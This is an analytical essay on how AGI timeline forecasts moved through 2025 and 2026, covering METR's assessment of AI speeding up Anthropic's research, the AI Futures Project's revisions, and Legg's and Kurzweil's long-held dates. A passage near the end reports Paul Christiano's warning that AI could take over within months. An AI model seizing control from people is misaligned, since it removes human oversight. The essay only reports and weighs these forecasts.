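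Developers could also retrain a model often on its own work. In the AI 2027 scenario, they do this weekly and then daily. Patel objected that his editors had never needed a specially built training program for each part of their job. Karpathy criticized reinforcement learning because, after a model makes hundreds of attempts at a problem, training strengthens every step of the attempts that reached the right answer, including the wrong turns. He said a person would review the attempt and keep only the good parts.

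Greenblatt thought human and AI learning differed only in degree. He argued that people also learn by noticing what went well and adjusting, but that AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each example. He thought AI was improving at both. This question is central to the debate over continual learning because a difference in degree can shrink gradually, whereas a more fundamental one may require a discovery whose timing nobody can predict.

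Patel (2025) sided with the second view in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments in which models rehearse skills such as using a web browser or Excel. He argued that this rehearsal was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not imminent if they wouldn't. This argument leaves out the possibility that rehearsed skills would be enough to speed up AI research. Patel expected the companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026 but thought the human-level version might take another five to ten years, which fits his earlier date of 2032.

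The evidence that winter concerned software. In *AI #149*, thezvi (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as reporting that he had submitted 259 sets of code changes in thirty days and that Claude Code, using Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, had written every line. A year earlier, the tool had worked for only seconds or minutes at a time. It became this useful without learning on the job as a person does.

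Cherny's report only partly weakens Patel's argument. Cherny works for the company that sells the tool and knows it better than almost anyone. He was also still deciding what to build. His employer had automated most of his typing but kept him in his job, roughly as Patel had predicted for white-collar work. Software is also the field where Patel expected written summaries to work best.

Scott Alexander still counts memory among his reasons for later dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 50% chance by 2034 of an AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and says that notes on a scratchpad may not make up for missing continual learning. He separately gives even odds that such an AI would take less than ten years to do half of those jobs in practice. Patel's 25% estimate and Karpathy's hired-intern standard combine capability with use in practice, which makes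 both men's dates sound later than a forecast of capability alone.

### Karpathy and Wiblin change their tone

Two months after calling coding agents "not net useful", Karpathy tried the newer ones. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, quotes him as writing that the code programmers write themselves was "increasingly sparse" and that a "magnitude 9 earthquake" was rocking the profession. On METR's chart, the gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 was only a little over half a doubling. But an agent starts to save time once checking and fixing its work takes less effort than doing the work oneself, so a small fall in its error rate can greatly change a programmer's experience.

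His remarks weakened the coding half of his October argument, though he did not say whether the new agents could handle code as unusual as nanochat's. The remarks were about programming and included no new date for AGI, so they are not evidence that he withdrew his ten-year estimate.

Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours host who had interviewed Cotra in October 2025, went through a similar reversal. According to Twyman, Wiblin looked at the data early in 2026, decided that AI was in a slump, and later admitted on his podcast that he had been wrong. Twyman mentions the revisions to AI 2027 as part of the pessimism at the time, although most of the delay in its forecast came from corrections to a model.

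Wiblin decided that Opus 4.5 had been the turning point. He also cited METR's doubling time, which had shortened from seven months to four, and Mythos, which seemed to have made six months of progress in three. His other main evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which would equal the world economy in early 2028 if it kept growing at the same rate. Twyman rightly treats that projection as a warning about extrapolation. Revenue shows that customers find the models useful, but it is weak evidence of when AI will match people at everything. Twyman reports no AGI date from Wiblin before or after the reversal, so there is no way to measure how far Wiblin's view moved.

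### Patel's revision in 2026

Patel's change is much easier to measure.

| Date | Estimate | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 50% by 2032 | AI that learns on the job as well as a person |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 more years | Human-level continual learning |
| Early 2026, as he recalled it in November | "at least the better part of a decade" | Superintelligence |
| 15 October 2026 | "a couple years" | AI that matches people in all cognitive domains |
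| 13 November 2026 | By 2030, possibly 2027 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field |

The October estimate comes from an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026). The November estimate comes from Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Because the newest milestone is at least as demanding as the one he had put at 2032, an easier definition can't explain the earlier date. He gave no probability for 2030, so that date is hard to compare with the 50/50 bets of 2025.

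He cited METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up, but METR published it on 5 November, three weeks after he had told Cowen "a couple years", so it can only have confirmed a view he already held. He says he changed his mind over three months, through debates and by watching AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics. On 11 August, near the start of that period, the Dwarkesh Podcast released a debate with Greenblatt about AI improving itself.

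Some of what he heard is impossible to verify. He told Cowen that someone at Anthropic expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months because of inside information that the person would not describe.

Patel still thinks missing learning abilities hold models back. When a reader who used AI at work commented under the November essay that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described, Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published on 24 November, that he had been arguing this for a year and a half and that it was "totally wrong" to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He therefore kept the first two steps of his 2025 argument and gave up the third. He now expects AI to automate AI research first, which is close to what Kokotajlo and Greenblatt had told him in June 2025. Waiting was reasonable, because they were relying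 on a forecast about AI research at the time, and in 2026 Patel had much stronger results from fields where answers can be checked. But the gap in his reasoning had been there from the start, and he could have given more weight to early dates while he waited.

### Naam's evidence from real work

Results inside AI companies are the best reason to doubt the new date. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates 80% horizons for real work of nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while benchmarks imply six to nine hours. He based the benchmark estimate on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, using the rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon has doubled with about every five points on the index. He based the workplace estimates on the companies' own success rates, and he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools,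 which narrows the gap.

Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from people new to a project, and an expert who already knows the field may work up to ten times as fast. The remaining factor of three or four probably comes from unclear instructions and unfamiliar projects, where an employee who had learned the job would have an advantage over a model that starts fresh every time.

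The pattern of failures also fits Patel's explanation better than Karpathy's. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, which puts their 50% horizon at a little over two hours. That is eight or nine times their 80% horizon, compared with about four times on METR's tasks. If the only cause of failure were small errors accumulating with each step, the ratio would be about three. The agents must therefore be failing many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length.

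Naam acknowledges that exponential growth can quickly close even a hundredfold gap. At METR's November rate, a constant gap of 33 to 41 times would delay a forecast by about a year and a half. His case for a much longer delay depends on the gap growing, and he bases that on the 80% horizon at OpenAI between June and October.

The results at lower success rates look less discouraging. On OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If success falls with task length as it did in October, the 50% horizon was doubling about every three months, roughly METR's pace. Much of this gain may have come before June, so Naam could still be right about the months since. Agents may also be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones, which is the problem Karpathy described.

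Naam also questions the evidence from Anthropic. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the company's acceleration, though they don't establish how much came from AI. Even if AI caused most of it, the speedup could have come from people giving agents many short tasks and checking the results. Patel's forecast depends on agents that can do research as well as the best people, including the parts that can't be scored automatically, but current agents are still unreliable after 15 minutes on everyday work inside AI companies.

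## Kokotajlo, Lifland and Paul Christiano in 2026: the return to near dates

Patel shortened his dates in the autumn of 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland had begun shortening theirs in the spring, three months after the AI Futures Project published a model that put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. They revised their estimates in April, August and November, each time to earlier dates.

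| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 (previously about 2030) |

The last row is for a later stage of the group's model, so an easier definition can't explain the earlier date.

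### April: a faster trend and a lower bar

Kokotajlo had written in December that he expected to shorten his estimate within one to three months. He did so on 2 April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). His and Lifland's medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the project's stand-in for AGI, also moved earlier by about a year and a half. Based on their January figures, that puts Kokotajlo's at about mid-2029 and Lifland's at about mid-2033.

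They listed four main causes. The first two were new data: they switched to METR's larger January set of tasks, and they added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The third was a shorter estimate of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon, which Kokotajlo cut from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. The new tasks showed a faster trend than the old ones, and the new models had stayed on it. The group also reexamined the older data points, which accounted for part of this revision.

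The fourth cause applied only to Kokotajlo. He had assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of three working years, but he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He changed his belief about how METR's chart relates to the milestone, not the milestone itself.

To compare the two changes, suppose an AI has an 80% horizon of two hours, a round figure for illustration, and a working year has 2,000 hours. A horizon of three working years is then 11.6 doublings away, which would take 64 months at the old rate and 46 at Kokotajlo's new one. Cutting the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months. The faster trend therefore saves 18 months, nearly three times as much as the lower requirement. Lifland's median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's without any cut in the requirement, which also suggests that the faster trend mattered more.

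The reason for the cut is hard to check. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd found Opus 4.6 slightly above METR's trend line at a 50% success rate, but on or slightly below it at 80%, the rate Kokotajlo's requirement uses. Kokotajlo was probably reacting to what the model could do in practice.

The group also cited evidence from outside the model. Claude Code had reached more than $2.5 billion in annualized revenue by early February, nine months after its release. Events were running at about 65% of the speed in AI 2027, a pace that would produce an Automated Coder in 2028. And some researchers at AI companies still expected automated AI research sooner than the group did. Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave these forecasts a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt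 that one would arrive by then. The argument is sound but weak, because enthusiasts at AI companies would probably expect early success even if it were far away.

### August: two more ways to set the date

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* on 16 August that their timelines "haven't changed much". Their chart shows Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians moving about half a year earlier, a small shift compared with April's. Kokotajlo's expected wait, however, fell from a little over two years to 15 months.

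The group changed its method more than its dates. When it used only time horizons, it had to guess what horizon an Automated Coder would need and how much the doublings would speed up. It therefore added coding uplift and revenue as measures, and each author chose how to weight the three.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the group tracks uplift minus 1 and, in the simplest version of its calculation, assumes that this quantity doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The table below repeats the calculation with one input changed at a time.

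| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None (Kokotajlo's medians) | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 for an Automated Coder, the full model's median | 25 | September 2028 |

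The present uplift is the most disputed input. METR's study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of 4 in an April survey, and Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labor as a whole. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise among these figures.

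Kokotajlo's doubling time is based on the staff surveys, in which uplift went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which taken literally is a doubling about every two months. The group lengthened it to three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and he lengthened it again to five, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. He argued correctly that staff who always exaggerate by the same amount still give the right growth rate, but enthusiasm for a new tool can grow faster than its usefulness.

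There were already reasons to distrust such surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey gave little evidence about risk. METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and added that people had answered similar questions badly in its earlier research. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) instead used Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He found that, if each line of code was as good as before, standard economic models all implied that researchers were more than twice as productive. He said that some of his colleagues disagreed.

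For the revenue method, the group fitted the leading AI developer's revenue to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and found that revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points. They then guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledged that it might have favored numbers that confirmed its existing views, although it had tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

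Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed about how late an Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030. Lifland put the chance by then at about 50%, and his 90th percentile was October 2070.

The August post also specified that the group's dates would from then on be forecasts of when each milestone would arrive if companies went as fast as technically possible. The group's earlier documents had implied an allowance for slowdowns, although some authors had not made one. Dropping such an allowance can only make a date earlier, so this change may account for a small part of the year's movement.

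### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Four METR researchers had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, where they interviewed about 15 key staff and saw internal data. According to the METR extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included the benchmark scores of unreleased models, trends in algorithmic efficiency, computing budgets and counts of code changes. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases.

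METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies more widely than this interval depending on the choice of method. Overall, METR judged that models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

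Anthropic had reported 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR raised the estimate to 1.9 by adding newer, unreleased internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October. Someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

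METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, rather than 1.9 times. METR called the 80% estimate very uncertain and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

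Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and did not yet do much research alone, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

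METR found no major shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. This matters as much to a forecast as the twofold figure, since extrapolations like Cotra's depend on the pace continuing to rise. But the finding is weaker, because METR's understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more information arrived, and it was not confident in its final view.

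A German version of the summary, uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's reasons why the estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, because Anthropic has also improved for reasons unrelated to AI, or because its growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again and more automation could raise them further. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, since research yields diminishing returns. Most of the project's staff came to believe in it, but the team still disagreed substantially.

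The full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions freely and state which of them depended on redacted evidence. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, agreed with many of its conclusions, and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

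The redactions matter more because not everyone trusts METR to be independent. It takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models, and it had already criticized Anthropic. METR compared the company's August risk report with a private version and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Mother Jones notes that a co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR depends on the company's cooperation. METR has since changed its rules to require a researcher in that position to withdraw.

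### The November update

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in response. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes the central passage, whose authors all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also gave a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They named METR's assessment as the biggest of many influences.

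They argued that if METR was right, AI's acceleration of AI research was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August the group had judged that the world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Both statements can be true because the August figure averages many of the scenario's predictions, including some about China and public opinion, while the November comparison covers only the acceleration of AI research. That acceleration matters most to the forecast because, in the group's model, it determines how quickly everything else arrives.

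According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one that occurred. Yet his dates changed less than the announcement suggested, because he had already expected an Automated Coder by November 2027. Forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher in the same year mainly shortened the gap he expected between the two. Lifland, whose median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030, changed his forecast more.

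In August, Lifland's 10th percentile for an Automated Coder was June 2027, so he probably gave the more advanced AI around a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. In November he thought it more likely than not. For his odds to rise that much, what he learned in between had to be roughly nine or more times as likely if such an AI arrives by the end of 2027 as if it doesn't.

A confirmed doubling of research speed could justify a factor of nine. If AI were within a year of automating AI research, it should already be speeding that research up greatly, whereas a doubling this early would be unusual if progress were slower. A true speedup of 1.3 would be much weaker evidence, because it could easily occur under slower progress too. Since METR would not be surprised by 1.3, Lifland's move seems to be near the upper limit of what the assessment alone can support. He had other evidence, but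 the group said none of it counted for as much.

The condition about slowdowns matters more with a date this close. The group published its forecast while calling for an industry-wide pause, and Amodei had argued in September for a slower pace. If companies slow down and no such AI appears in 2027, the forecast will not have failed, but it may be impossible to score because nobody will know what would have happened at full speed.

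### Christiano's warnings and Greenblatt's threshold

Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three days of Hinton Lectures in November and a long interview to Patel. Mowshowitz, who praises both in *AI #196*, says Christiano thinks progress is on course to become very rapid very soon, and that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants AI companies to pause until they have much better methods for aligning AI with human intentions and keeping it secure.

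Three versions of his view circulated that month, and they concern different events.

| Account | What might happen | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, describing the lectures | AI smarter than people | within 18 months, or by about May 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, summarizing the interview | takeover by AI | 6–12 months, or May to November 2027 |
| Christiano, quoted by Mother Jones | a disaster with very many deaths, or the overthrow of the government | 6 months, or by about May 2027 |

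The most alarming of the three versions is the closest to Christiano's own words, and he called it only "a reasonable chance", speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. One reader might take that phrase to mean 5% and another 40%. None of the versions is a median, so they can't be compared with Lifland's 2027 or used to show how far Christiano's own estimate has moved. Mother Jones describes a disaster by May as an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom think such risks are a few years away. The magazine also mentions that Christiano is married to Cotra, who works at METR, so their warnings are weak evidence that two people reached the same conclusion independently.

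Greenblatt's figures are more useful, although they concern the speed of research and give no new date for AGI. He had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as Mowshowitz reports, so the top of his range barely reaches the bottom of METR's. Redwood Research, the AI safety organization where he works, had also published *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. The post asks Anthropic to release the survey question and how long staff took to answer it, and to state what its leaders believe the real speedup is.

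Whether METR's finding meets Redwood's condition depends on how total progress relates to labor. By Cotra's arithmetic, METR's central estimate implies a labor boost well above Redwood's 4x threshold, but the low end of METR's range implies a boost of only about 2.6x. Given that uncertainty, a reader who accepts Redwood's threshold could reasonably either radically shorten their timelines or leave them unchanged.

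### Too much weight, or too late

Critics of the November revisions think that forecasters gave one redacted assessment too much weight. A skeptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that it "is missing too much". The 1.9 is based on Anthropic's index of tasks that a program or a rubric can score, whereas the work Naam examined at Google and OpenAI was much messier. Naam acknowledges that he has hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published the kind of detail that OpenAI has. His figures therefore can't show that METR was wrong about Anthropic.

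OpenAI's small increase on a similar measure is a better test, because many of its staff use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day. If AI help alone doubled the pace of research, OpenAI should be seeing much of the same effect. Anthropic may have better tools, or it may be recovering from the slow early growth that METR warned about, in which case part of its speedup would fade. OpenAI's result is a good reason to doubt that the whole field has accelerated. It is weaker evidence against the forecast itself, because only one company needs to build the first Superhuman AI Researcher.

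Mowshowitz complained, by contrast, that the forecasters should have moved months earlier. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card, the safety document published with the model, had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 about six weeks before, and the Haiku card had followed with 1.7. Todd had extrapolated Anthropic's data on the share of its research that Claude leads, and projected that Claude would lead most of it by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In mid-October, the contents list of thezvi's *AI #190* already described timelines as "moving into [AI] 2027". Mowshowitz made only minor changes after METR's assessment because he had already made his major ones.

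His complaint is strongest on the number itself, since a forecaster who accepted 1.7 in October learned little from 1.9 in November. But almost all the earlier evidence came from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and METR had found its February survey unconvincing. It was reasonable to wait for someone outside the company to look at the data. METR added a check by outsiders who had seen the unreleased models, ruled out faster growth in computing power, and judged that AI had caused most of the speedup.

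The judgment about AI's role is the most important new finding and the hardest for outsiders to check. Someone who trusts METR has a good reason to have revised their timeline in November instead of October, but anyone else has learned little since the Haiku card and should have revised by then or not at all.

Mowshowitz also disagreed with some of the forecasters' revised estimates. Although he had accused the group of being late, his own date was later than theirs. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

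## Shane Legg, Ray Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge: dates held for decades

Most of the forecasters who moved to 2027 in November 2026 had expected AGI much later ten years before. By the end of 2009, Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg had all published dates no later than 2030, and Kurzweil and Legg have said much the same ever since. Keeping a date is harder than it sounds, because a forecaster who learns nothing new has to move it later as the years pass without AGI.

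### Vinge's range and Kurzweil's year

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, predicted in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, so he named calendar years to avoid "relative-time ambiguity", which also makes forecasts like "five to ten years" hard to track. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he gave no probability. His event was broader than AGI because it included people made more intelligent by computer links or biology. He died in 2024.

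Kurzweil, an inventor and author, set out his forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. Extrapolating from the long fall in the price of computing, he expected a $4,000 machine to match that speed by 2019. He expected the software to take about another decade, so he forecast human-level AI by 2029.

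In 2019 a $1,000 graphics card performed a little over 10^13 calculations per second, so $4,000 in 1999 money bought a few hundred times less computing power than Kurzweil had forecast. The largest supercomputers, however, reached about 2 × 10^16 as early as 2012. He still kept his 2029 date. The date seems to depend less on the computing trend than on his guess about how long the software would take, which can't be derived from the trend.

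In 2002 Kurzweil tied his date to a checkable outcome by betting the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation, by 2029. He repeated the year in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and told the Guardian that June that he had stayed consistent and that 2029 was now a conservative estimate. He also said AI might still trail the best people at a few skills, such as writing prize-winning screenplays, for a few years after 2029. This loosens the prediction slightly and would make a near miss easier to excuse.

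### Legg's date was 2025 before it was 2028

The AI Futures Project credits Legg with giving a 50% chance of human-level AGI by 2028 since 2001. But in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post of 7 December, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to write his beliefs down as a distribution that year, the mode was still about 2025, but the mean was 2028 because the probability he gave to the 2030s raised it. He put 90% of his probability between 2018 and 2036, and said he had not become more pessimistic.

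In a blog post on 31 December 2011, Legg left his forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". The post gives no median, though IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023) traces his 50-50 forecast to his 2011 blog.

The 50% figure does date from 2011, but it comes from a different source. In an emailed questionnaire about AI risk, Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. That is a much wider distribution than the one on his blog. He probably thought of both as the same forecast, but as the years pass, the two distributions imply quite different predictions.

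In 2009, Legg based his estimate partly on hardware. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10^18 calculations per second by 2020 and concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer. The remaining problem was finding the right algorithms, and he thought neuroscience was narrowing the search. Researchers already had a fair idea of how the brain learns from reward. They understood the cortex much less well, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce generative models powerful enough to fill its role.

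That last guess was broadly right. Large language models are generative models, and the first impressive ones appeared around 2019. However, the techniques he listed, such as deep belief networks, did not produce them. The claim about computing power looks worse. Legg mentioned a supercomputer, due within about a year, that would perform 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. That machine would take nearly a million years to perform the 6 × 10^29 FLOP in Cotra's 32-second example.

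In 2023 Legg explained the forecast differently. According to IBTimes UK, he said that reading Kurzweil's book in 2001 had convinced him that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades, which would reward anyone who found algorithms able to use them. This explanation matches what happened more closely than his 2009 post does. But it is a recollection from after ChatGPT's release, so the 2009 post is better evidence of what he foresaw.

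### How much a date should move when nothing happens

The rule for updating on non-arrival is short. Let F(t) be the probability a forecaster originally gave to AGI arriving within t years. If s years have passed without it, the chance that it arrives by year t becomes

P(arrival by t, given none by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The forecaster removes the probability assigned to past years and scales up the rest to total 100%. The new median is the time at which F reaches halfway between F(s) and 1. This rule moved Ana's median from 2032 to 2040 when 2028 passed.

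Legg's blog forecast can go straight into the formula. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post on the estimates of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives a reason for choosing this shape: a forecaster is about as likely to be wrong by twice as many years as by half as many. Assume that Legg's curve starts at the end of 2011, so that his mean is 16 years away and his mode 13. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm,

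mean = exp(μ + σ²/2) = 16

mode = exp(μ − σ²) = 13

Dividing the mean by the mode gives exp(1.5σ²) = 16/13, so σ is 0.372 and μ is 2.703. The median of a log-normal is exp(μ), here 14.9 years, which puts the median of Legg's blog forecast in December 2026, more than a year before 2028.

If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2026, 14 years in, the chance of arrival before 2028 is (0.574 − 0.431) / (1 − 0.431), or 25%, since the curve gives F(14) = 0.431 and F(16) = 0.574. The new median is where F reaches 0.716, at 18.5 years, or mid-2030. If Legg learned nothing else, fourteen years without AGI should have moved the median later by three and a half years.

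The table repeats the calculation for the dates on which he restated his forecast.

| Date | Median on the 2011 curve | Chance before 2028 | Chance by the end of 2028 | What Legg said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2011 | December 2026 | 57% | 64% | mean 2028, mode 2025 |
| October 2023 | end of 2028 | 42% | 51% | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | mid-2030 | 26% | 37% | 50% by 2028, for minimal AGI |
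| September 2026 | start of 2031 | 17% | 30% | still 50% by 2028, for minimal AGI |
| 25 November 2026 | early 2031 | 15% | 28% | over 50% before 2028, then 65% |

Legg's October 2023 estimate, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, is almost exactly what the 2011 curve gives after twelve years without AGI, if "by 2028" means by the end of that year. He could have calculated it from that curve alone. Press reports that he had kept the same forecast since 2011 were wrong, because his median had moved by two years even though he still named 2028.

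The questionnaire gives a different answer. Its three dates also lie close to a log-normal curve, with a median of 2028 and a wider spread. After twelve years without AGI, the median moves to about 2034 and the probability of AGI by the end of 2028 falls to about 29%. Raising that to 50% would take evidence about two and a half times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't, and GPT-4 and ChatGPT could easily have been such evidence. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* also lists a 2023 estimate from Legg of 80% before 2037. The blog curve would have given 89% and the questionnaire curve about 60%, so his views by then were somewhere between the two.

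Legg's curve gives AGI a yearly chance that is still rising, from about 13% in 2026 to 15% in 2028. Each year without AGI pushes his median later but doesn't lower his estimate for the next year. The rise comes from the shape he chose in 2011, not from anything that happened afterward. An Open Philanthropy report on AGI timing instead starts from the many years in which researchers have tried and failed to build AGI, and each further failure lowers its estimate for the following year.

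As its window closes without the event, a forecast with thin tails, such as Vinge's, implies that the event is increasingly likely to happen soon. If "surprised" meant a 5% chance before 2005 and 5% after 2030, with the rest spread evenly, then at the start of 2026 the forecast would give a 78% chance of superhuman intelligence within five years, solely because 21 years had passed without it. A sensible forecaster would by then start to doubt that the chance of a date after 2030 was only 5%.

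Kurzweil never published a probability distribution. If his median had been the end of 2029, with uncertainty proportional to what Legg gave on his blog, the fact that AGI had not arrived by mid-2024 should have moved his median to late 2034. To keep 2029, he would have needed evidence strong enough to move the median about five years earlier.

### Good news, an easier milestone or no updating

Legg has kept his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50% since October 2023, while the time remaining has shrunk from more than five years to little more than two. On the 2011 curve, the chance by the end of 2028 fell to 37% in December 2025 and 30% in September 2026. Keeping the estimate at 50% required evidence that multiplied the odds by 1.7 as of December 2025 and by 2.4 as of September 2026. If "by 2028" means before 2028 begins, the factors are about 3 and 5.

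None of these factors is large. METR's horizons grew from minutes to many hours over those three years, and a forecaster could justify a factor of five on that alone. It is stranger that progress, which came in bursts, offset the passing time so exactly. Rounding to the nearest ten percent would hide some of the movement in Legg's estimate, as would repeating a familiar line to each interviewer. He hasn't published a calculation that would distinguish the two.

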